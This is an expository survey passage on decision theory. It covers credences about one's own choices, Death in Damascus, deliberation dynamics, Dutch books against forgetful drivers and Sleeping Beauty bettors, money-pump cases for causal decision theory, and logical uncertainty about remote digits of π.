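Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, gives reasons to think Levi's sense is too narrow. She agrees that predicting and deciding are different. To predict whether you will lose a match, you look for evidence about how well you and your opponent play. To decide whether to lose it on purpose, you look for reasons for and against losing. But she thinks you can do both at once. Suppose a close friend tells you that you will end up adopting a child. You trust her judgment and are sure she is right, but you haven't yet made up your mind. As you come to see the reasons for adopting, you don't have to forget what she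 told you. If anything, you will be more impressed by how well she knows you.

Hieronymi thinks a decision is pointless when the outcome doesn't depend on it. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of a fatal illness that nothing she does can change. She is uncertain about the illness but has nothing to decide. You are certain about the adoption, but it won't happen unless you decide on it, so it would be a mistake to just wait for it.

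### Where does the credence go?

Most people on both sides agree that the diner can have a credence in the morning about what she will order, and another once she has decided. If the strong thesis is right, the first credence has to disappear when she picks up the menu, even though she may have learned nothing new. Hájek points out that conditionalization, the Bayesian rule for responding to evidence, never makes a credence disappear. The thesis would also rule out some other credences. If Hájek is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq, the thesis implies that he can't have a credence that she will worry until he has decided.

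Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think that such gaps are common and harmless. They imagine Miss Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. She found new evidence at lunch and is now thinking it over. Reporting that she is 75% confident would be misleading, and there is no new figure to report yet. Real people take time to update their beliefs, and Liu and Price suggest that the diner is updating her view of what she will drink.

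But Miss Marple has new evidence, which is a reason to set her old figure aside, whereas the diner may only have started to think about wine. Liu and Price also accept that we could describe Miss Marple as keeping her 75% and marking it as out of date. They think much of the dispute is about whether to call such a state a credence.

They say the same about the disagreement between Levi and Joyce. In Joyce's account, the diner becomes more confident that she will decide on white as she comes to see it as the better choice. This would normally be wishful thinking, but here the belief helps make itself true, so having it gives her evidence for it. Ramsey would have called her state of mind an intention still forming, and said that beliefs about what she will do come afterwards, whereas Joyce counts that state as partly a belief. Joyce agrees with Levi that "I will probably do it, so I should"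 is bad reasoning. But he thinks an agent must have probabilities for her acts, because we need them to explain how her decisions cause what she does, even though they don't help justify it.

If Joyce is right, the diner is another exception to the 2012 claim that an agent can't know, before deciding, a probability that depends on what it will decide. She may know how confident she is that she will choose white, and that confidence may be justified, because it is part of how she decides.

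### Conditioning on each act

Spohn also has a simpler argument that doesn't involve bets. An agent chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is, so a probability for the act plays no role in her choice.

Jeffrey's theory seems to require an agent to have probabilities for its own choices. It treats acts as propositions, and in its original form it gives every proposition a probability. For example, the value of studying depends on the probability that a student passes given that he studies. By the usual definition, this is the probability that he studies and passes divided by the probability that he studies, which is a probability for his own act.

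But the probability of the act cancels out. Suppose the student's credence that he will study is 3/7, and his credence that he will study and pass is 27/70. His credence that he will pass given that he studies is 27/70 divided by 3/7, which is 0.9. If he were 1% confident that he would study, the calculation would be 0.009/0.01, which is also 0.9. So Jeffrey's theory gives acts probabilities, but its recommendations don't depend on how large they are, as long as they are above zero. Rabinowicz suggests that an evidential decision theorist who accepts the strong thesis could keep the conditional probability of 0.9 and leave out the act's probability of 3/7. Levi accepts a theory of that kind but rejects Jeffrey's original one.

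This supports the commenter in the 2012 thread who said that the prior never changes and the agent simply conditions on each act in turn. The student can keep his 0.5 in passing and his 3/7 in studying, because neither number affects his choice. (The driver who conditioned on each policy was less fortunate, because he also had to decide how to count intersections.)

The method fails when an act has probability 0, because the conditional probability is then 0/0. Researchers who study programs that reason about their own code discuss an extreme example called the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Suppose it is certain that it will take the five. To compare the bills, it needs to know how much it would get given that it takes the ten, but the usual formula leaves this undefined.

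Some philosophers, including Hájek, treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. The agent can then have a credence about what it gets if it takes the ten, even though it is certain that it won't take it. But its other credences hardly constrain this one, so it could be certain that it would get nothing if it took the ten. It would then take the five, as it predicted, and never find out what happens when it takes the ten.

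An agent that relies on proofs can get into the same position. For example, a program with access to its own code could search for proofs of how much money each choice yields. Once it has proved an amount for each choice, it takes the bill with the larger proven amount. Let S be the statement "If I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0."

1. Suppose the program finds a proof of S. It takes the five and gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
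2. It doesn't take the ten. In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so the second half of S is true too.
3. The program can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if S is provable, then S is true.
4. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement.

So there is a proof of S. If the program finds this proof before one that the ten is worth $10, it will take the five, even though it ranks $10 above $5 and has made no logical error.

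Giving every possible act a positive probability avoids dividing by zero, but it doesn't ensure that the agent takes the ten. Hájek lists many philosophers who accept some version of this requirement, called regularity. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.001 that it will take the ten, but only because its arm might malfunction, in which case it would tear up the bill. Given that it takes the ten, it expects to get nothing, so it still prefers the five. If it instead picked a bill at random once in every thousand choices, it would mostly consider cases in which it took the ten and kept it. A causal decision theorist would say that the agent should have asked what would happen if it took the ten, not what its taking the ten is evidence of.

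Like the driver who settled on a policy of 4/9, the agent who takes the five keeps making a poor choice partly because it predicts itself accurately.

### Death in Damascus

Causal decision theory can give different advice depending on how likely the agent thinks he is to do something. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the theory's formula for evaluating an act as a sum over hypotheses about how the things an agent cares about depend on what he does. Each term is the probability of a hypothesis times the value of the act if that hypothesis is true. These probabilities aren't conditional on the act, so the act's own probability doesn't always cancel out.

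The standard example comes from a 1978 paper by Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A man has to spend tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city he will choose and is waiting there. Suppose that Death's predictions are right 90% of the time, whichever city the man picks, and that the man values surviving at 100 and dying at 0. Let x be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that Death is in Aleppo should then be 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), or 0.1 + 0.8x. Death's location doesn't depend causally on what the man does now, so he uses this figure for both options. Going to Aleppo is worth 90 − 80x and staying in Damascus is worth 10 + 80x.

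| Credence that he will go to Aleppo | Credence that Death is in Aleppo | Causal value of Aleppo | Causal value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 74 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 26 | 74 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 10 | 90 |

The more confident he is that he will go to one city, the better the other looks. But for an evidential decision theorist, both cities are worth 10 whatever x is, because the man has a 10% chance of surviving given either choice. If the ride to Aleppo reduced his payoff by 8, he should stay in Damascus whatever x is according to evidential decision theory, but only if x is above 0.45 according to causal decision theory.

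This is a serious objection to Spohn's claim that probabilities for acts play no role in decisions. To calculate the causal value of either city, the man needs a credence about where Death is, and that credence, together with Death's record, determines x.

### Ratifiability and deliberation

Jeffrey suggested in 1983 that an agent should look for a ratifiable act, meaning one that is still best once the agent supposes that it has decided on it. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable and taking only the closed box isn't, because even an agent that has decided on the closed box would get another thousand dollars by taking the open one too. The test requires a distinction between deciding on an act and carrying it out, since it compares following through on a decision with not doing so. But the agent doesn't need a credence about which decision it will make, because it supposes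 each one in turn.

The man in Damascus has no ratifiable choice. If he decides on Aleppo, he is in the last row of the table, where Damascus looks better. If he decides on Damascus, he is in the first row, where Aleppo looks better.

In Brian Skyrms's 1990 model of deliberation, as Hájek explains it, an agent starts with credences about what he will do and uses them to calculate the expected utility of each option. He then raises his credence in any option whose expected utility is above the average for all the options, weighted by his current credences. He repeats this process until his credences stop changing.

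Suppose the man starts with x = 0.2. Aleppo is then worth 74, and his average is 0.2 × 74 + 0.8 × 26 = 35.6. Under one simple version of the rule, he divides the difference between Aleppo's value and his average, 38.4, by 100, adds the result to x, and rescales his two credences so that they add up to 1. This gives x = 0.584/1.384, or about 0.42. Aleppo is now worth only about 56, so the next step is smaller and raises x to 0.46. The step after that raises it to 0.48, and x continues to approach 0.5, where the cities look equally good.

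If his credence is 0.5, he can know it and have no reason to change it. A man who refused to revise a credence of 0.2 would pay up to 48 for a ride to Aleppo, though he would be no more likely to survive there than in Damascus, where he could have stayed for free.

The model doesn't settle which city he should choose, since at 0.5 he may choose either. It doesn't improve his chances either. He values each city at 50, but Death will still be waiting for him nine times out of ten. He would have an even chance of escaping if he could toss a coin that Death couldn't predict, but being 50% confident of each choice isn't the same as tossing one. Frank Arntzenius nevertheless treats such credences as a decision in their own right, which he calls a mixed decision.

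The driver without a die had a similar problem, with a balancing point of 80% instead of 50%. But according to *Lost memories and useless coins*, Skyrms's simple models don't work for him. They leave out how his choices at the two intersections could differ while he deliberates, and they can disturb the pattern of credences he should have about where he is.

Rabinowicz thinks changes of mind like the man's are one reason to let agents have probabilities for their own acts. He thinks these probabilities also save effort, since an agent needn't spend long on an unattractive option that she is very unlikely to choose. Spohn replied that decision theory is not a theory of how people deliberate. Hájek thinks a rational agent may have such probabilities and sometimes must, as when the diner decides by tossing a coin. In his view, they mainly serve to represent her uncertainty, which she has whether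 or not it affects her choice.

Levi draws the opposite conclusion from cases like Newcomb's problem. Writers often describe the predictor by saying how likely you are to take one box given that it predicted you would. But to compare your options, you need to know how likely it is to have predicted one box given that you take one. To calculate that from the first figure, you need a probability for the prediction, which brings in a probability for your choice. Levi thinks you shouldn't have one, so he denies that these are proper decision problems. His objection doesn't apply to the version of Death in Damascus above, which gives Death's accuracy for each choice the man might make. The evidential decision theorist can value both cities at 10 from those figures alone, while the causal decision theorist also needs to know how likely the man is to go to each city.

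## Can someone profit from an agent that fixes such a probability?

The man in Damascus who refused to revise his credence would have paid up to 48 for a ride that didn't improve his chances, and the seller would have kept the money. The student and the driver also chose badly, but nobody gained from their mistakes.

An agent can get less than another policy would have given it, lose money on average to an opponent, or lose money however things turn out, as in a Dutch book. Piccione and Rubinstein's version of the absent-minded driver's case shows only the first kind of loss. By holding α at 3/5 and switching to p = 1/3, the driver averages 1 per trip instead of 4/3, but no one receives the difference. He even does better on some trips. For example, if he rolls a 2 and then a 3, the worse policy takes him home, while his original plan would have taken him to the motel.

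To find out whether someone could profit from a driver like this, we have to let him bet.

### The forgetful passenger

The passenger in Aumann, Hart and Perry's *The Forgetful Passenger* does bet. Before he leaves, he won't pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if he ends up at the motel, but he will at any intersection. He always knew he would reach an intersection, so it seems he should have decided at the start whether to buy the ticket.

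A bookmaker might try to profit by buying a ticket from him at the start for $27 and selling him an identical one at an intersection for $32. He would accept both trades because he values the ticket at $25 at the start and $33.33 at the intersection. The two tickets would cancel out, and she would keep $5.

But she also has to choose where to sell the ticket. If she comes only to the first intersection, and he knows this, he can infer from her arrival that he is there. The ticket is then worth $25 to him again, so he refuses it. If she comes to every intersection, she sells him two tickets on the longer trips. In four typical trips, she pays him $108 at the start and collects $100 on the one trip when he reaches the motel. She also sells him six tickets for $192 and pays out $200 on them, so she loses $16 in all.

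The passenger's change of mind is reasonable because the ticket's average value depends on where he buys it. At the start or the first intersection, it loses him $5 on average. At the second intersection, he has an even chance of reaching the motel, so it gains him $20 on average. He reaches the second intersection on half of his trips, so buying at every intersection makes him an average of −5 + 1/2 × 20 = $5 per trip. He would prefer to buy only at the second, but he can't tell which one he is at. At the start he knows he isn't at the second, so he has no reason to buy.

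He hasn't abandoned a plan either. If you asked him at the start what he should do at an intersection, he would say he should buy, and he does. Aumann, Hart and Perry add that buying at the present intersection is better whatever he does at the other one.

They give another example, in which the passenger forgets but never passes through two places that look the same. His probability of reaching a particular destination is 1/3 at the start and is sure to become 1/2. We can get these numbers from three equally likely routes: one crosses a red bridge, one crosses a green bridge, and the third crosses both. Suppose he forgets each bridge once he has crossed it. When he sees a red bridge, he can rule out the route with only a green one. That leaves two equally likely routes, so his probability of being on the third route rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The same happens when he sees a green bridge. Since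 every route has at least one bridge, he knows beforehand that his probability will rise to 1/2.

### Milano and Perea's theorem

The passenger's two probabilities fit together, so the bookmaker couldn't exploit him. Milano and Perea work out when the driver's two probabilities fit together. A trip is safe if it ends at home or at the motel. This happens exactly when the driver gets past the first intersection, so before he sets off, his credence that the trip is safe is p, the probability with which he plans to continue. His credence that the trip is safe when he sees an intersection is q.

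A bookmaker offers him one bet before the drive and another at every intersection he reaches:

| | Safe | Disastrous area |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the drive | a | b |
| Bet at each intersection | c | d |
| Total if he accepts every time | a + 2c | b + d |

He makes the later bet twice on a safe trip and once on any other. Milano and Perea assume that he considers each offer by itself and accepts if its expected payoff is positive. Provided p and q are strictly between 0 and 1, they prove that no bets of this form can guarantee him a loss if and only if

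q/(1 − q) = 2p/(1 − p).

In other words, his odds on safety have to double when he sees an intersection. Multiplying out gives q − pq = 2p − 2pq, so q = 2p/(1 + p). Counting intersections gives the same figure, because he sees an average of 1 + p per trip, and 2p of those are on safe trips. At p = 2/3, q is 4/5.

To see why the condition protects him, suppose he accepts both bets. Because he accepts the later one, qc + (1 − q)d is positive. Dividing by 1 − q and using the doubled odds, we find that 2pc + (1 − p)d is positive too. The earlier bet is acceptable only if pa + (1 − p)b is positive. Adding these together gives

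p(a + 2c) + (1 − p)(b + d) > 0.

The two totals can't both be negative, since an average of them is positive.

Now take a driver who thinks that seeing an intersection tells him nothing about how his trip will end. His credence in safety is 2/3 in the bar and still 2/3 on the road. A bookmaker can offer him these bets:

| | Safe | Disastrous area | Expected payoff to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet before the drive | 19 | −22 | 5.33 |
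| Bet at each intersection | −10 | 21 | 0.33 |
| Total | 19 − 20 = −1 | −22 + 21 = −1 | |

He accepts every offer and loses 1 wherever he ends up. A driver with q = 4/5 would value the later bet at −3.8 and turn it down.

The bookmaker hasn't tricked him. He knows the stakes beforehand, and he knows that she makes the same offer at every intersection, so her arrival gives him no clue about where he is.

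### Counting the other bet

That driver lost because he considered one bet at a time. When offered the bet at one intersection, he could reason that he will give the same answer at the other. If he accepts, he will lose 20 on a safe trip, not 10. With a credence of 2/3 in safety, accepting is worth 2/3 × (−20) + 1/3 × 21, or about −6.3, so he would refuse. The bookmaker could then no longer trap him with these bets, even though his credences are unchanged.

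This is how an evidential decision theorist reasons, whereas a causal one looks only at what the present bet adds.

A different pair of bets also guarantees a loss for the evidential driver if his credence in safety at an intersection is 4/5. Suppose the bookmaker offers him a bet before the drive that pays −21 if he is safe and 69 if he isn't, and then a bet at each intersection that pays 10 if he is safe and −70 if he isn't. He values the first bet at 9. He values the second at 4/5 × 20 − 1/5 × 70 = 2, because he expects to win it twice on a safe trip. He accepts both and again loses 1 whether or not he is safe.

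In the terms of the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, a credence of 2/3 in safety at an intersection is the halfer's and 4/5 is the thirder's. The table shows what each kind of driver thinks the later bet in each pair is worth:

| Driver | Value of −10 if safe, 21 if not | Value of 10 if safe, −70 if not |
|---|---|---|
| Causal halfer | 0.33, accepts | −16.67, refuses |
| Evidential halfer | −6.33, refuses | −10, refuses |
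| Causal thirder | −3.8, refuses | −6, refuses |
| Evidential thirder | −11.8, refuses | 2, accepts |

The causal thirder and the evidential halfer are safe from every pair of bets of this form. Both accept the later bet exactly when 2pc + (1 − p)d is positive. The factor of 2 comes from the thirder's credence or from the halfer's expectation that he will bet twice. These are also the two combinations under which a driver who plans to continue two thirds of the time has no reason to change his mind.

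So Milano and Perea's theorem shows that q should be 4/5 only if the driver ought to consider each bet separately. They have him do so because he has no immediate control over his answer at the other intersection. But when they choose a policy for him, they let his behaviour change at both intersections together, which gives 0.53. If he treated bets as he treats driving, he would value them like the evidential thirder, whom a bookmaker can exploit. The theorem may therefore support their credence, but not continuing with probability 0.53.

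### The dispute about Beauty's bets

Philosophers had already argued about such bets in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Hitchcock's *Beauty and the Bets* (2004) offers a Dutch book argument for the thirder's answer. The bookmaker bets with Beauty on Sunday and again whenever she wakes. He sleeps and is woken on the same schedule as Beauty, so that he knows no more than she does. A halfer who considers one bet at a time loses whether the coin lands heads or tails.

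Bradley and Leitgeb (2006), in *When betting odds and credences come apart*, reply that Hitchcock is wrong to assume that Beauty's credences should match the odds at which she would bet. The evidential halfer in the table, for example, has a credence of 2/3 in safety. But he accepts exactly the bets that would be worth taking, one at a time, at a credence of 4/5, so inferring his credence from his bets would give the wrong number.

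Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, find Bradley and Leitgeb's criticism unconvincing, but they have serious worries of their own about Hitchcock's argument. They construct another Dutch book in which someone tells Beauty that it is Monday before she makes her second bet. We can do something similar to the driver:

1. In the bar, the bookmaker offers him 20 if he is safe and −30 if he isn't. With a credence of 2/3, he expects to gain 3.33 and accepts.
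2. When he reaches the first intersection, she tells him which one it is. A halfer who simply rules out being at the second is now only 50% confident that he will be safe.
3. She offers him −21 if he is safe and 29 if he isn't. He expects to gain 4, so he accepts and is certain to lose 1 overall.

She makes the later offer only once, so it doesn't matter whether he is a causal or an evidential decision theorist. But a halfer who returns to a credence of 2/3 when he learns where he is, as some halfers recommend, would refuse the second bet. The argument therefore counts only against halfers who don't return to 2/3, and their view was already odd because it required the driver to doubt a fair die.

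In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz argues that a halfer Beauty can be open to a Dutch book without being irrational. He rejects the alternative view that Beauty's credences differ from her betting odds. Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the controversy to a puzzle about three players in randomly distributed black and white hats, where a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against the group even though each player is rational. The comparison helps because the driver at two intersections is a bit like a group whose members can't consult one another.

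### A seller who predicts the buyer

The driver's bookmaker needed someone with an unusual combination of credences and decision theory. A causal decision theorist can lose money to an opponent even in a single decision, without forgetting anything.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two closed boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted his choice and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. They agree that her predictions are 75% accurate, and he cannot randomize his choice in a way that she can't predict.

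Whichever box he buys, it contains money only if she made a mistake, so on average it is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 and he loses $0.25. An evidential decision theorist makes this calculation and buys nothing.

A causal decision theorist can't affect yesterday's prediction, so he uses his present credences about it for all his options. The table gives some examples:

| Credence that she predicted: neither, box 1, box 2 | Value of buying box 1 | Value of buying box 2 |
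|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 0, 0.8, 0.2 | −$0.40 | $1.40 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | $1.10 | $1.10 |
| 1, 0, 0 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

In every row, at least one box looks worth buying. Let r be his credence that she predicted he would buy neither. Each box contains money unless she predicted he would buy it, so his credences that box 1 is full and that box 2 is full add up to 1 + r. At least one of them must therefore be 1/2 or more. He expects to gain at least 1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from that box, so he buys it, but he loses 25 cents on average.

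As soon as the buyer has paid, he learns which box he chose, agrees with the seller that it is probably empty, and wishes he had bought the other.

No other probability for the seller's prediction would have prevented the causal buyer's loss, just as no fixed probability would have made the student study. He loses because he holds that probability fixed when he compares his options. An evidential buyer can have the same credences and still decline, because he considers what the box probably contains given that he buys it.

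### Paying to avoid the offer

So far the buyer loses only on average, and evidential and causal decision theorists disagree partly about what "on average" means. So Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20.

He can keep all his money by refusing on both days. But on Monday he knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and he can't bind himself to refuse. He treats that purchase like any other future event and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays the $0.20.

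The seemingly simpler scheme of selling him a box and then charging him a small fee to undo the purchase might fail, because a buyer who foresaw that he would pay the fee might never buy the box.

The Monday choice isn't really where he goes wrong. An evidential decision theorist who knew that he would become a causal one overnight would pay too. Nor does the seller need to know more than he does. A third party could make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them over closed. (The next section takes up bettors who can calculate more than the agent.)

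Abram Demski had made a related argument in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, an online post that he later replaced with a better version. He claimed that you can make a Dutch book against a causal decision theorist if what it expects an act to cause differs from what it expects conditional on the act. The seller exploits this difference when the buyer values a box at $1.50 or more before choosing it and $0.75 afterwards.

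### Can the buyer be unpredictable?

The seller could profit even if, as a defender of causal decision theory might argue, nobody could predict the buyer so well. The buyer is going to take one of the two boxes, so the seller would be right half the time by guessing. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in the box she expects him to leave. He would still value one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, and she would make an average of $1 − 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.055 per sale.

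People are often predictable even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors, a game with much the same structure. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program, anyone who had its code could predict its choices completely.

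The buyer could choose a box by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. If she fills only one box, he would then get $3 half the time and gain $0.50 on average. But standard causal decision theory never strictly prefers tossing the coin to buying the box that looks best, so it still allows him to buy predictably. The seller could also watch him and empty both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing it would then cause him to lose his dollar, so he would go back to choosing a box directly.

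Schwarz blames the standard theory for letting the buyer act on the credences he had before deliberating. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, he prefers a version in which an option must have the highest expected utility at the moment of choice. By then, the buyer has evidence about what he is going to do. Suppose the buyer is certain that he will buy box 1, and that the seller, when she is wrong about a purchase, has predicted the other box. Box 1 is then worth −$0.25 to him and box 2 is worth $1.25, so he can't rationally buy box 1. The same is true of box 2. If he is certain that he will buy nothing, both boxes are probably full and he would rather buy one.

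No choice is stable, so Schwarz recommends that the buyer remain undecided. If the seller can't predict how the buyer's indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average, does better than the evidential decision theorist, and has no reason to pay on Monday.

If she can foresee it, he has no stable state. Schwarz sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box would be right. He thinks buying nothing is intuitively better, though he could understand someone who said that no option is then permitted or forbidden. A buyer who expects to make a foolish purchase on Tuesday has a good reason to pay $0.20 on Monday, and Schwarz isn't sure how bad that would be.

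This makes the case less like a Dutch book, since causal decision theory would no longer support both steps. But it doesn't show how a predictable buyer can avoid losing money, and Oesterheld and Conitzer want a theory that works for predictable agents too.

### Plans and ranges

A causal decision theorist could instead follow the plan that he would have committed himself to on Monday. Refusing on both days is better than paying $0.20, so he would never pay. This wouldn't help if the seller offered him the boxes with no earlier choice. Following earlier plans also gives earlier choices a strange importance. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines him on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On one version of the theory, he should take only the closed box, because he would have wanted to commit to that on Thursday, before the predictor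 examined him. The same version says he should take both boxes if he was never offered the peppermint, because he then had no choice to make before the examination.

The buyer might also refuse to settle on one set of credences about the prediction. If he uses a range of probability functions and judges each box by its lowest expected value across that range, he may buy neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that gets him an extra thousand dollars under every function in the range.

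The range has to be wide, though, because a box is worth less than its price only if the buyer's credence that it contains money is below 1/3. A buyer whose credence for each box ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 values either box at $0.20 or more and still buys one.

Elga thought that a rational agent must accept at least one of his two bets on H. The boxes are a similar pair, because the seller has filled at least one of them, yet an agent loses money by buying the one that looks better. This doesn't refute Elga, who set aside bets whose outcome may depend on whether the agent accepts them. But it means that his argument can't show that the buyer must have a precise credence, and that having one may cost a causal decision theorist money.

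### Losses that remain

Oesterheld and Conitzer regard their offer as a "devastating counterexample" to standard causal decision theory. Schwarz is more troubled by a case that Dmitri Gallow published in the same year. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, where A follows C. A reliable predictor has already predicted which box the agent will end up with. That box contains $0, the next one $100, and the remaining one a debt of $100.

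Suppose the agent takes A. If it is sure that it will keep A, then B probably contains $100, and swapping would gain it $40 after the fee. If it is sure that it will swap, then A probably contains the debt, and swapping would lose it $60, while keeping A would lose it $100. So it swaps either way, and if the predictor never makes mistakes, it always loses $60. An evidential decision theorist keeps the first box and breaks even.

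Gallow compares the agent at the two stages to separate people who bring about a result that is bad for all of them. Schwarz objects that such people must have conflicting aims, whereas this agent wants the same total payoff at both stages. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor puts a debt in the agent's first box if the agent will swap and nothing in it otherwise. He considers the set-up unfair to causal decision theorists, though he admits that it seems odd to pay $60 to swap no matter which box you took.

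Evidential decision theory isn't always safe either. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that it can favour one choice beforehand and another later, and they mention a variant of Sleeping Beauty that Conitzer devised in 2015. In one such case, Beauty wakes on both days. If the coin lands heads, she wakes once in a grey room and once in a room that is equally likely to be white or black. If it lands tails, she wakes once in a white room and once in a black one. Whether she finds herself in a white room or a black one, her credence in heads should be 1/3.

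On Sunday a bookmaker offers her a bet that pays 28 if the coin lands heads and −22 if it lands tails. It is worth 3 on average, so she accepts. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her another that pays −30 if the coin landed heads and 10 if it landed tails. If she takes accepting in one room as evidence that she would accept in the other, she expects to win 20 on tails. She then values the bet at 1/3 × (−30) + 2/3 × 20, or about 3.33, and accepts. In total she loses 2 whichever way the coin lands. A causal decision theorist with the same credences would count only the 10 from the current bet, value it at −3.33, and reject it.

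## What is a non-transparent probability?

The 2012 objector thought that an agent shouldn't have a prior for something that depends on its own choice. The commenter who replied in the *Stupid Questions Open Thread Round 4* thought that an agent could have such a prior, and even regard it as unchangeable, as long as the agent didn't insist on knowing what the prior was. Some details of the prior may be unavailable while the agent is making a decision, but they are easier to use in later decisions.

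Suppose the student with the exam will in fact study. On the commenter's view, the correct probability that he will pass is 0.9, and it was 0.9 before he made up his mind. His choice determines which value was correct all along. He can't use the 0.9 to decide whether to study, because he doesn't yet know that it applies to him, but he can use it afterwards. Suppose a place on a summer course costs 3 and is worth 4 to him if he passes and nothing if he fails. Once he has decided to study, the place is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so he should pay for it, whereas at his earlier credence of 0.5 it was worth only 2.

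### Must any value you know be wrong?

The commenter thought the objector had misplaced the fault. The trouble came from assigning probabilities arbitrarily, and so incorrectly, and not from assigning too many of them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The correct probability depends on what the agent will decide.
2. The agent doesn't yet know what it will decide.
3. So the agent doesn't know the correct probability.
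4. So if the agent has assigned a value that it does know, it has assigned the wrong one.

The third claim follows from the first two only if knowing the probability would let the agent infer his decision. The driver could infer his, because his credence that he is at the first intersection should be 1/(1 + p). If he knew that the correct credence was 3/5, he could infer that he would continue with probability 2/3. But suppose the student can study alone or with a friend, and has a 0.9 chance of passing either way. He may know that he will do one or the other, and so know that 0.9 is correct, while he is still choosing between them.

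The second claim also has exceptions, such as the driver who had settled on p = 4/9 and the person whose friend correctly told her that she would adopt a child. The last step is mistaken too, because not knowing a value is different from having the wrong one. A driver who guessed 3/5, for example, might be right by luck.

It is also unclear what "correct" means here. If the student is 3/7 confident that he will study, a credence of 0.5 in passing fits everything he knows. It is wrong only compared with the probability that someone who already knew his decision would assign. A strict subjectivist could deny that this probability is the student's own.

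A more modest claim still holds, which is that an agent can't base a decision on a probability it can get only by finishing that decision. Such a probability is non-transparent, but probabilities can also be non-transparent for reasons unrelated to choice.

### A distant digit of π

Sometimes the calculation would take too long. Savage considered someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking observed that to comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than she stood to win. Suppose a ticket pays $10 if the digit is a 7, and computing the digit costs $20. Most people would value the ticket at about $1. Under standard Bayesian theory, it is worth either $10 or nothing, depending on the digit.

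*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why, using the 87,653rd digit. If one statement implies another, a coherent agent must be at least as confident of the second as it is of the first. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". An agent that is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be just as certain that the digit is a 7. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

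A defender of the transparency reply could say that the bettor *is* certain about the digit and just can't read her own certainty. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) describes a case that makes this hard to accept. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a difficult logic problem by noon. With seconds to go, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a nearby note, which would take only a tiny effort to look at. If Watson already had a credence of 1 in the answer, looking would gain him nothing, so under the rule of maximizing expected utility he shouldn't make the effort. But of course he should look. So the credence that ought to guide Watson isn't the one he would have based on logic alone.

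### Logical ignorance without irrationality

Dutch book arguments seem to forbid Watson's uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, note that a bookmaker who knows a logical fact can inflict a sure loss, in de Finetti's sense, on anyone who doesn't. If Watson is 40% confident of a sentence that is a contradiction, the bookmaker can charge him $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if the sentence is true, and she will never have to pay out.

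Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, answers with an idea of Hacking's. According to the Dutch book argument, an agent is irrational if she chooses one option when another does better in every possible world. This leads to logical omniscience only if we exclude logically impossible worlds. Hacking proposed that we include every world that is personally possible for the agent, meaning every world she hasn't yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means. Someone who has never seen the proof that there are infinitely many primes may not have ruled out a world with finitely many. Watson's loss is then like that of a man who bets on a match without knowing that the bookmaker has already heard the result.

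On this account, you learn logic the way you learn anything else, by eliminating possibilities. Pettigrew's example is a student drawing up a truth table for Peirce's Law, a formula that is true in all four rows, though not obviously. Suppose she starts 60% confident that it is a logical truth, and thinks that if it isn't, exactly one row is false. She gives each row a 10% chance of being the false one.

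| Rows she has found to be true | Her credence that the formula is a logical truth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1 |

She could also ask whether the table is worth finishing. If someone offers her a $100 ticket on the formula for $50, she expects to gain $10 by buying it immediately. If she finishes the table first, she has a 60% chance of gaining $50 and otherwise keeps her money, so she expects to gain $30. She should therefore be willing to spend up to $20 worth of effort on finishing it. Pettigrew similarly uses a theorem of Good's about the value of information to decide when logical ignorance deserves criticism. He still holds an ideal agent, which has no limits on computing or storage, to logical omniscience.

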